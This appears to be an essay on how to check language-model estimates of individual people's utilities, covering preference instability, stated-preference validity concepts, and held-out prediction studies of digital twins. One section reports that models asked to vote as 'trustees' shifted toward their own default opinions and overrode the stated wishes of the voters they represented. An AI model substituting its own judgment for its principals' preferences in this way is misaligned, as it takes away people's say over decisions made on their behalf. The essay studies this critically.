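# Validating Language-Model Estimates of People's Utilities Without a Ground Truth

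## What an imputed utility is and why there is no true value to compare it with

An imputed utility is a language model's numerical estimate of how much a particular person values an outcome. Such estimates are attractive because weighted votes, bargaining rules and cost–benefit analyses all require figures for what each person stands to gain or lose, and few people have time to provide them for every decision. The estimates are hard to check because nobody can observe how much someone values a park in the way they can observe whether it rained after a forecast.

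Take a town with one vacant plot and three proposals for it: a park, a clinic and a car park. A language model interviews each resident for a quarter of an hour and then scores each proposal from 0 to 100 on that resident's behalf. A rule adds up the scores, and the proposal with the highest total wins. For three residents the result might look like this:

| | Park | Clinic | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
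| Ana | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Chen | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 100 |

The example, in which the town gets its park, is invented, but its parts exist. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou, 2024) describes a system in which language-model agents play a planner and thousands of residents. The planner agent drafts a land-use plan, the resident agents discuss it, and the planner agent revises it. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) describes a related approach called virtual democracy, in which designers fit a model to each individual, let the models vote, and combine the votes with a voting rule.

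### Rankings and intensities

A utility is a number that represents preference, and it is higher for outcomes a person prefers more. Ana's row in the table contains both ordinal and cardinal information. The ordinal information is her ranking of the outcomes, which is park, then clinic, then car park. The cardinal information is the size of the differences between them, and her row puts the clinic 60 percent of the way from her worst outcome to her best. The town's rule uses both. If the model had given the clinic 90 instead of 60 in Ana's row, her ranking would be the same, but the clinic's total would rise to 210 and the clinic would win.

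In expected-utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, the 60 means that Ana would be indifferent between getting the clinic for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the park and a 40 percent chance of the car park. This fixes where the clinic lies between the other two, but not the zero or the unit of the scale. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 2 and adding 10 gives 210, 130 and 10. The step from clinic to park is still two-thirds the size of the step from car park to clinic (80 against 120, where it was 40 against 60), and the same lottery still matches the clinic.

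A positive affine transformation multiplies a utility scale by a positive number and adds a constant. Under expected utility, any two cardinal representations of the same preferences differ only by such a transformation, a result that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) credits to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Squaring Ana's numbers, which is not a positive affine transformation, gives 10,000, 3,600 and 0. This keeps her ranking but makes the upper step almost twice the lower one.

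The rows 100, 60, 0 and 210, 130, 10 describe the same preferences, but the second gives Ana twice as much weight in the town's total. A rule that adds utilities across people therefore needs a convention for setting each person's zero and unit, and Ana's preferences don't determine one.

### What the number could be about

We can't judge whether 60 is right until we decide what it estimates. It could estimate at least four things, which can differ for a single person. Asked today, Ana says she wants the park. If the park and the clinic each came with a yearly levy and the car park did not, she might choose the car park to save money. After an evening discussing the plans with her neighbours, she might value the park and the clinic equally. And if she has a weak heart and the nearest doctor is forty minutes away by bus, the clinic might be by far the best option for her long-term interests.

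Even "after reflection" can mean more than one thing. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir, et al., 2025) describes a small investor who generally supports climate-friendly corporate proposals but makes exceptions for industries where they work or have a financial interest. This investor might vote differently in a hurry than with the time and resources to study the proposal, and their vote might change again after deliberating with other shareholders. A model could try to predict any of these three votes.

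The choice of target greatly changes what a model does. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as their constituents would, while a trustee votes for what the trustee judges to be good for them. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. They then asked four models, all since superseded (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku), about ten contested policies and five on which experts largely agree.

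One of the delegate prompts reads "Predict how this person would vote on the given issue." A trustee prompt begins "Predict the short- and long-term impact on the person if the policy passes", and it requests a score from 0 to 100 for each horizon, both for passing and for failing. The researchers combined the two scores for each option as

U(α) = α · u_short + (1 − α) · u_long,

where α is the weight on the short term, and counted a "yes" if passing scored higher than failing. (A second version used scores for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.)

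On the contested policies, the trustee votes moved towards the model's default, meaning the vote it gave without a biography. Claude Sonnet's delegate votes matched its default for 57 percent of the profiles, and its trustee votes, with the weight on the long term, matched for 72 percent. For GPT-4o, the match rose from 63 to 83 percent. Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Most of the movement came from poorer profiles and from Republican ones, whose agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19 to 62 percent. Agreement fell slightly for Democratic profiles, from 92 to 86 percent.

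On the policies with an expert consensus, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. This may reflect better judgement, but the models' defaults agreed with the experts on these questions, so the votes moved towards the model's own opinion in both cases. The experiment cannot show whether a model has identified what is good for someone or substituted its own view for theirs.

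Margaret, one of the imaginary voters, is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps support her daughter and grandchildren. The delegate prompt produces a "no" to a government pension for everyone over 65, on the ground that she believes in self-reliance. The trustee prompt produces scores of 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term with the pension, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so "yes" wins for any value of α.

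Maria, also a Republican, looks after elderly parents. Her delegate vote on universal healthcare is "no" as well. Her trustee scores are 55 and 70 if it passes and 75 and 50 if it fails, which makes "yes" worth 70 − 15α and "no" worth 50 + 25α. The two are equal at α = 0.5. Whether universal healthcare is in Maria's interest depends on a weight that the researcher picks and can't determine from her biography.

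Nobody can ask Margaret or Maria which of these they would accept, since both exist only as text, a limitation that Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. If Margaret were a real voter, her ballot would be a fair test of the delegate estimate but little help in testing the trustee one. Fulay and colleagues also point out that much of the research on AI representatives scores models against survey answers. Researchers who do this have already chosen the delegate estimate over the trustee one.

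### Answers that the question helps to make

The most modest target the town could settle for is what Ana would say if someone asked her. Even then, a long line of psychological research suggests that there is often no fact for an estimate to match, or at least none until someone asks her.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often build their preferences while answering a question, and that different questions lead them to build different ones. He compares such preferences to the third umpire's pitches in an old baseball joke, which he takes from Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

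The best-known evidence is the preference reversal. In three experiments reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered a total of 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a lower chance of a larger win. The participants first chose between the bets and later priced each one separately. Many who chose the safer bet put the higher price on the riskier one.

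After one such experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed a student about two bets. Bet A gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 and otherwise lost 100. On average they are worth almost the same, about 385 and 386 points. The student chose between them three times and picked B each time. He also priced both bets three times, A at 500, 650 and 550 points, and B at 400 every time. His choices consistently imply that he valued B more, but his prices consistently imply the opposite, so his answers don't settle which bet he valued more.

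Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation for the pattern is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough, so a big prize inflates the price. When people choose between bets, the probability of winning counts for more. The effect also appeared in a Las Vegas casino, where the two researchers offered gamblers a choice between an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips (with a loss of 24 otherwise) and a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 (with a loss of 5 otherwise). Slovic reports that 87 percent of those who chose the first bet asked a higher selling price for the second.

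The economists Grether and Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding, with controls for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This shows that people can learn to make their prices and choices consistent, but not that one underlying value guided both from the start.

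Slovic also describes a case much closer to the vacant plot than bets are. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and an upgraded computer, and to state a cash value for each. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but gave the computer a higher cash value. If the town's model used residents' answers about which proposal they wanted, and a rival model used their answers about what each proposal was worth to them in dollars, the two could rank the proposals in opposite orders for the same resident and both accurately reflect what that resident said.

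Reversals concern the order of options, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested the dollar amounts people assign to them. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Each student then stated the most they would pay for each product, which economists call willingness to pay. The answers had a real chance of leading to a purchase, under a procedure that rewards stating one's true maximum.

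The digits should not have affected what students offered. Yet students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth. In every product category, students with above-median numbers stated values 57 to 107 percent higher than the other students did.

Unfamiliarity does not seem to explain it. In another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, 132 participants listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone, so they knew what they were pricing, and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Before naming a price, some answered a hypothetical question about hearing it for 10 cents and others about hearing it for 50. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

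Within each group, though, the prices were sensible, with longer sounds priced higher in stable proportions. The paper's title refers to this pattern, in which people's later answers fit their first one, but the first one is partly an accident. Anyone who looked only at one person's prices would see an orderly set of values and could not detect the accident. It is less clear how long its effect lasts. Ariely and colleagues think that the first valuation has a lasting influence on later ones of a similar kind, whereas Simon (2008) found signs that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them afterwards.

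### How far the instability goes

People can still have preferences before an interviewer asks about them. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The anchoring data also show a good deal of stability. More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the lesser one, regardless of their social security numbers. In a further experiment with sounds, Ariely and colleagues had participants rank the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The anchor that had changed their prices did not affect this ranking.

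Bishop and Boyle (2019), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, cite ten studies in which economists repeated a survey on the value of public goods at a later date and found the values reliable. They also cite a review that compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a lake or what they pay for a house near one. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones, and the two correlated strongly. Such agreement seems unlikely if people made up their answers on the spot.

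These comparisons are mostly between sample averages, which can hold steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so a stable average doesn't show that each person's utilities are stable. Even someone who answers steadily within each format can be inconsistent across formats, as the student with the two bets was. The evidence doesn't establish a law, but I think it suggests that Ana probably has a ranking of familiar things, and that she may well not have an exact utility of 60 for a clinic she has never had to put a value on.

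### A vocabulary for values that nobody can observe

Economists have faced this problem for decades. Some things people value, such as the survival of a wetland they will never visit, have no market and leave no trace in behaviour. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, 2017) notes that surveys are the only available way to measure such values. The field that runs these surveys is called stated-preference economics.

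It does have a definition of the true value. Bishop and Boyle write a person's true willingness to pay for an improvement from Q⁰ to Q¹ as the amount WTP that satisfies

v(P, Q⁰, y) = v(P, Q¹, y − WTP),

where v is the utility the person can reach given prices P, environmental quality Q and income y. In words, it is the payment that would leave the person exactly as well off with the improvement as without it. The definition is precise and of no use as an answer key, since indifference is a state of mind that no one else can observe. Bishop and Boyle compare estimation to archery. A reliable archer's arrows land close together, and a valid archer's arrows land around the bull's-eye. In this field the bull's-eye is invisible, and if Slovic is right there are targets on which nobody has painted one yet.

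So the field judges estimates by indirect evidence, and it has names for the kinds:

- Content validity is whether the procedure describes the outcomes and poses the question well enough to capture the intended value at all.
- Construct validity is whether the estimates behave as a measure of that value should, and it takes two forms.
  - Theoretical validity is whether the estimates move as theory predicts, for example whether support for a policy falls as its cost rises.
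  - Convergent validity is whether different ways of measuring the same value agree.
- Criterion validity is whether the estimates agree with a measure thought to be closer to the truth, such as real payments.
- Reliability is whether the answer survives repetition.
- Consequentiality is whether the people answering believe that their answers could affect what happens.

No single item on the list is decisive. Two methods can agree because they share a bias, and disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. Bishop and Boyle therefore treat validity as a matter of degree, judged by the weight of evidence, and they give most weight to criterion tests where these are possible.

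Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, apply the whole vocabulary to language models, using a water-quality survey as their trial. They warn that passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent but not that they are correct. They also find that criterion validity and consequentiality have no direct counterpart for a model, because it never pays and has nothing at stake. Imputed utilities have less of this problem because Ana's row represents an actual person, who can answer questions that the model has not seen, answer them again next month, and pay the levy or refuse to.

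## Predicting answers the model has not seen

The most common way to check estimates like Ana's is held-out prediction. A researcher collects a person's answers, hides some of them, builds the estimate from the rest, and has the model predict the hidden ones. The score is how close the predictions come to what the person said. The town could ask Ana twenty questions about local spending, give the model sixteen of her answers, and keep back four. Those four are facts about Ana that the model did not help produce, though they are not a ground truth about what she values, since she might have answered differently in another format. If the model can't predict them, the town has little reason to believe its estimate of 60 for the clinic.

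### What to hold out

Researchers hide quite different things, and some are much easier to predict than others.

| What the researcher hides | What the model may still see | The same situation in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | The person's other answers, and other people's answers to the same question | Ana skipped the question about the clinic |
| People | Other people's answers to the same questions | A new resident never took the survey |
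| A whole topic | The person's answers on other topics | The survey had no questions about land use |
| A whole study | Answers from other studies, often by other people | The town borrows a model trained on surveys from elsewhere |

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) names three versions of the task. Missing-data imputation fills in answers that some respondents did not give. Retrodiction fills in answers for years in which a repeated survey left a question out. Unasked opinion prediction estimates answers to a question that appears nowhere in the training data.

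A new proposal for the plot calls for unasked opinion prediction. The town has Ana's answers on other matters, but nobody has answered a question about the proposal. The test that matches this decision keeps the same people, hides everyone's answers on the topic, and takes the hidden answers from a later date than the visible ones. Hiding a random fifth of Ana's answers is an easier test. Questionnaires often contain near-duplicate questions, and a model given the fact that she walks in the woods every week can easily predict that she wants more green space.

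In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments and used them to fine-tune (further train) existing language models. The improvement depended on what was held out of the training data. Fine-tuning brought the predicted distribution of answers 71 percent closer to the real one for new conditions of experiments that the training data partly covered, 49 percent closer for new outcome questions, and 26 percent closer for entirely new studies.

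In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the town's, using a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The models received a person's answers from before 2023 and predicted that person's later answers to a different type of questionnaire. In one task, they used answers to one-off surveys on topical matters to predict answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires on subjects such as health, work and politics.

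For 500 respondents in that task, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of the answers exactly with no information about the person. With a profile of the person and the most relevant answers from their years of earlier responses, it matched 53.1 percent, a gain of only about five points. The best of the three models in the study reached 53.6 percent.

### High accuracy without knowing anyone

Many studies score predictions by how far they miss, as a share of the scale:

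accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

A miss of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives an accuracy of 0.833. A predictor can score well on this measure with no information about the individual. Suppose the town holds back three questions, which residents answer from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The figures in this example are invented.

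| | Safer crossings | Street market | Late-night bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 40 | 30 |
| Ben | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Chen | 95 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 60 | 20 |

Someone who has never met these residents predicts the average answer to each question, 90, 60 and 20, for all three of them. The nine errors add up to 100 points, or about 11 each, so the accuracy is 89 percent. But because the predictions are identical for every resident, you can't tell from them that Ana is unenthusiastic about the market or that Chen strongly dislikes the bars. This method is called the item-mean baseline (an "item" is a survey question). In a real test, the researcher computes the average from other people's answers, so that the person's own answer doesn't affect the prediction.

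A model could predict the differences between residents exactly but get the average answer to each question wrong. If its predictions are 15 points too low for the crossings and the market and 15 points too high for the bars, its accuracy is 85 percent, which is below the baseline's, even though it ranks the residents correctly on every question.

Correlation can separate the two predictors if the researcher computes it across people within each question. For the market question, this measures whether the residents with higher predictions also gave higher answers. The average gives everyone the same prediction, so it has no variation to correlate and gets no credit, while the model with the wrong levels gets a perfect 1. Correlating across questions within a person, for example by comparing Ana's three answers with the three predictions for her, gives the average a high score. Its correlation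 is 0.89 with Ana's answers, 0.97 with Ben's and 0.98 with Chen's, because all three residents like crossings more than bars.

Correlation within a person is relevant to imputed utilities, since Ana's row compares outcomes for one person. But a town needs separate estimates for each resident mainly where residents rank the outcomes differently, and the correlation within each person can be high even if the estimates don't show at all who disagrees.

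### Twins in nineteen new studies

The largest test of this kind so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. The researchers went back to participants in Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A total of 1,784 of them took part across 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or the likelihood of applying for a job. Each person's twin, built on GPT-4.1 with that person's full record in its prompt, answered the same questions.

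To find out what the record contributed, the researchers repeated the exercise with 14 demographic facts per person, with no personal information, and with random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

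Random answers already score 0.629, so most of the apparent 75 percent is no achievement. The step from no personal information to 500 answers is worth 0.014, and the difference between the full record and the demographics is too small to distinguish from chance. (The correlation for a model with no personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the versions.)

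Giving the model the record more than doubles the correlations, so the record looks more useful by this measure. The correlations are still low, since a correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical question.

Accuracy and correlation can diverge because a twin's predictions may rank people correctly without matching their actual ratings. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and one with the full record might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point per person, but only the one with the full record ranks them correctly. On the study's actual question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892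 to 0.907.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 0.175 of the scale from the answer the same model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented. In the town, this would make the estimates for Ana, Ben and Chen too similar to one another and too close to the model's default answers.

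An earlier project that built twins from two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that the project computed its correlation across questions for each participant, which is the easier direction, as the invented example shows. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned down. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are not an upper limit, although using a newer model did not improve the correlation in this comparison.

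### Against the average answer

Peng and colleagues compared their twins with a model that knew nothing about the person. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) instead compared model predictions with the average human answer on four datasets. For each dataset, they used either the original researchers' predictions or the model those researchers had released. The figures below are from the revised version of November 2026.

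| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| Kolluri and colleagues' held-out studies, their fine-tuned model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The baseline is more accurate than the model in every row. The definition of accuracy differs between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The baseline also does better on correlation within a person. In the 19 studies, the model's predictions correlated with a person's answers at 0.350 on average, compared with 0.415 for everybody else's answers.

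In one respect the contest is unfair to the models, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the very question at issue and the models don't have those. The last column avoids the problem by removing the average from the comparison. If z is person p's answer to question i, ẑ is the model's prediction, and z̄ is the average human answer to the question, then

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (z − z̄) with (ẑ − z̄)]²,

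computed over all pairs of people and questions together. It measures how well the model predicts the ways in which people depart from the average. The item-mean baseline predicts no departures, so it has nothing to offer here.

Misjudging the average answer still lowers a model's de-meaned R². The hypothetical model that ordered the residents perfectly but was 15 points off in level would score 43 percent, because subtracting the human average doesn't remove its errors of level. Subtracting the model's own averages from its predictions instead would raise its score to 100 percent. Ahn and colleagues found that this change raised the de-meaned R² in the 19 studies from 4.44 to 5.70 percent, so errors of level are not the main reason it is low.

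The 4.44 percent is not due to chance. The researchers shuffled the predictions 10,000 times, matching people with predictions meant for others, and the highest de-meaned R² they got was 0.036 percent. The models do capture something about individuals, but not much. Part of what they miss is noise in people's answers, which no model could predict but which researchers can measure by asking the same questions again.

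How much the predictions capture also varies by question. The election survey has the highest figure, but it covers only four questions. The model did well on party identification and ideology (about 19 and 21 percent) and captured almost nothing on patriotism (0.05 percent). In Twin-2K-500, the predictions captured far more of people's particular views on ten policies than of their particular answers to most other questions. These results are moderately encouraging for a town that wants to predict views on policies, but less so for anyone who hopes to extend the method to unfamiliar kinds of outcome.

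Giving the model more information about the person helped in the 19 studies. The figure rose from 0.10 percent with no personal information to 2.19 percent with demographics and 4.44 percent with the full record. With a summary of the person's traits, it was 2.50 percent, barely better than with demographics.

The records seem to contain predictive information that the language model doesn't use. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts each answer from a weighted sum of the facts in the record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. It reached 9.00 percent in the 19 studies and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500, about two and three times the language models' figures. But the regression learns its weights from other participants' answers to the target question, so a town could use it only after surveying some residents about the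 new proposal. A language model can make its prediction without waiting for a survey.

Fine-tuning on human answers, the other obvious remedy, made things worse in both cases where Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after:

- In the 19 studies, de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 to 2.31 percent when GPT-4.1 had trained on the participants' earlier answers. The answers became more varied, with a typical spread of 93 percent of the human one where it had been 63 percent, but the added variety mostly went to the wrong people.
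- In Twin-2K-500, the fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.89 percent, compared with 5.28 for the original, though its predictions covered fewer participants.

Fine-tuning can look much better if the test reuses questions the model was trained on. Kolluri and colleagues trained their model on 170 studies and kept 40 aside. On a measure of how well a model tells people apart, their model with ordinary supervised training scored 7.57 percent on the training studies and 0.73 percent on the other 40. GPT-4o mini, without that training, scored 1.50 and 1.77 percent. The fine-tuned model scored about five times as high as GPT-4o mini on the studies it had seen, but less than half as high on new ones. The gain that Kolluri and colleagues report for entirely new studies is in matching the distribution of answers, which a model can do while assigning the answers to the wrong people.

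How much this matters depends on which rule the town uses to choose a proposal. If the town adds up scores, giving Ana, Ben and Chen the average row for the three proposals (about 67 for the park, 60 for the clinic and 33 for the car park) produces the same totals as their real rows, and the park still wins. Other rules depend on who wants what. The Nash bargaining rule multiplies together each person's gain in utility over having no agreement, then picks the option with the largest product. Suppose no agreement is worth 0 to each resident. With the average rows, the park's product is about 296,000 and the clinic's is 216,000, so the park wins. With the real rows, the park's product is 100 × 0 × 100 = 0, because Ben gets nothing from it, and the clinic wins with 60 × 50 × 70 = 210,000.

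### Where the predictions do better

The item-mean baseline can be calculated only after people have answered the question. A model that could predict the average beforehand would be useful even if it had no information about individuals, and there is fairly good evidence that language models can sometimes make such predictions.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to read pairs of invented life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other features, and the analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers had published the survey or its results. This is a stricter safeguard than hiding part of an existing dataset, because the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

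The benchmark was another person's choice between the same two stories. Two people agreed 61 percent of the time (a correlation of 0.22). The model agreed with a person roughly 66 percent of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and roughly 68 percent when it reasoned first (0.36).

A predictor can outdo another person at predicting someone's choices simply by knowing the majority view. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two stories. Two people picked at random both choose the first with probability 0.49 and both choose the second with probability 0.09, so they agree 58 percent of the time. Someone who always names the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret much of their result this way. By their estimate, the model sides with the majority's true preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs, and perfect knowledge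 of the majority would have produced correlations of only 0.38 to 0.39.

So the model comes close to the best possible item-mean prediction on a subject for which no averages were available. The researchers also estimated the value of each of 28 basic stories in terms of income, once from people's choices and once from the model's. The direct-answer model's values rose one for one with the human values and accounted for 84 percent of their variation. Its values for longer life and hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human ones.

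These results did not extend to individuals. The researchers told the model a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about their attitudes, but its predictions did not meaningfully improve. The researchers say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six small language models on half the volunteers' choices, along with facts such as their age, education and political orientation, and then used the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7 percent of the time,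 compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. This is a sensible baseline because voters in an election have to accept a whole programme at once. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons (six models, two kinds of voter and two programmes). They also got 65 to 77 percent right when both proposals came from the same programme, where the bundle rule makes no prediction, so their predictions evidently reflect more than party loyalty.

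They may contain little about the individual, though. The test held out people, not proposals, so the models had trained on other volunteers' choices among the same 67 proposals. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, and a model that learned which ones would beat the bundle rule without distinguishing between two voters on the same side. A harder benchmark would be to predict whichever proposal more of the training half had chosen. The test resembles the situation of a town that has surveyed half its residents about the plot and wants to predict the other half's answers, and the models look useful there. The proposals' popularity, estimated from the choices of only 5 percent of the volunteers, matched their popularity in the full group with an R² of about 30 percent. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the R² to about 75 percent.

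### When the options are nearly tied

So far, every wrong prediction has counted equally, no matter how close the options were. This convention makes a large difference in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). The study's 26 participants compared pairs of hypothetical results for the American heart-transplant system. Each result was described by six measures, including the years of life gained per donor heart and survival on the waiting list. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm estimated the weight each participant gave each measure, and a result's utility was the weighted sum of its measures. Each participant then answered ten new comparisons to test these weights.

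The researchers scored these answers with several margins. With a margin of 0.1, a prediction counts as correct if the weights give the person's chosen option a utility no more than 0.1 below the other option's. For example, if the weights give the two options utilities of 0.32 and 0.30 and the person chooses the second, the prediction is wrong with no margin but correct with a margin of 0.1. Participants could also answer "too close to call", which they did 12 times.

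| Margin | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The same weights and the same people thus produce a score of 76 or 94 percent. Some margin is reasonable, because if two options really are worth almost the same to someone, their choice is close to a coin toss and predicting it wrongly would do them little harm. In the right-hand column, raising the margin from zero to 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so most of the errors were on pairs that the weights placed close together.

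But a margin also makes the test easier to pass, because any pair within it counts as a success whichever option the person picks. For someone with the study's average weights, the utility of a possible result runs from 0.04 to about 0.50, so a margin of 0.1 covers more than a fifth of the range. Weights that put every pair within the margin would score 100 percent but be useless for predicting choices. The score is therefore informative only alongside the share of pairs inside the margin or the accuracy on the pairs outside it.

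Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether language models could do better than the weighted sum. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the models received these explanations along with the participants' earlier answers. With no margin, the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent of these participants' new answers. The best language model, GPT-6 Luna, predicted 73.1 percent on its own and 79.2 percent when its prompt included the weights. Each participant answered ten new questions, so out of 130 answers the weighted sum predicted twelve more than the model on its own and four more than the model with the weights. A difference of four answers is too small to establish that the weighted sum is better.

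## Asking people the same questions twice

When a model mispredicts one of Ana's held-back answers, the model may be wrong about her preferences, or she may have given an answer she wouldn't give again. If she rates the street market 40 today and 55 next month, no single prediction can match both ratings. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions twice. The agreement between the two rounds, which psychologists call test–retest reliability, gives a rough idea of how much of a model's error comes from people's inconsistency.

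### Dividing by the person's own score

The simplest allowance for inconsistency is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = (share of a person's answers that the model matches) / (share that the person matches when answering again).

If a model matches 60 percent of Ana's answers and Ana matches 80 percent of them a fortnight later, the model's normalized accuracy is 75 percent. (Some papers use the same name for accuracy as a share of the scale, which needs no second round.)

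The best-known study to use this ratio is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, along with a personality test and other tasks, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model answered as each person, using demographic facts, the interview, the person's answers to other survey questions, or the interview and those answers together. The researchers did not score survey questions that largely duplicated another question or part of the interview.

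The study was originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its April 2026 revision reports normalized accuracies of 83 percent with the interview, 82 percent with the survey answers, 86 percent with both, and 74 percent with demographics alone. The latest version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, also reports the raw agreement. Participants reproduced 79.5 percent of their own answers, and the last column below shows the raw agreement divided by that figure.

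| Source of the predictions | Raw agreement | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Most common answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |

Giving everybody the most common answer yields a normalized accuracy of 75 percent, so demographic facts add almost nothing. With both the interview and the survey, the model's raw agreement is 13.5 points higher than that of the most common answer, while the participants' own second answers are 20.2 points higher, so the model closes about two-thirds of the gap. That is less impressive than 92 percent, but much better than the digital twins discussed above, which were less accurate than the average answer.

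Other evidence also suggests that these predictions are specific to the individual. For 200 participants, the researchers also ran the model with no personal information. The demographic version's answers matched these generic answers on 75 percent of questions and the real person's answers on only 61 percent. When the model was given the interview and survey, its answers matched the generic ones on 64 percent of questions and the person's on 73 percent.

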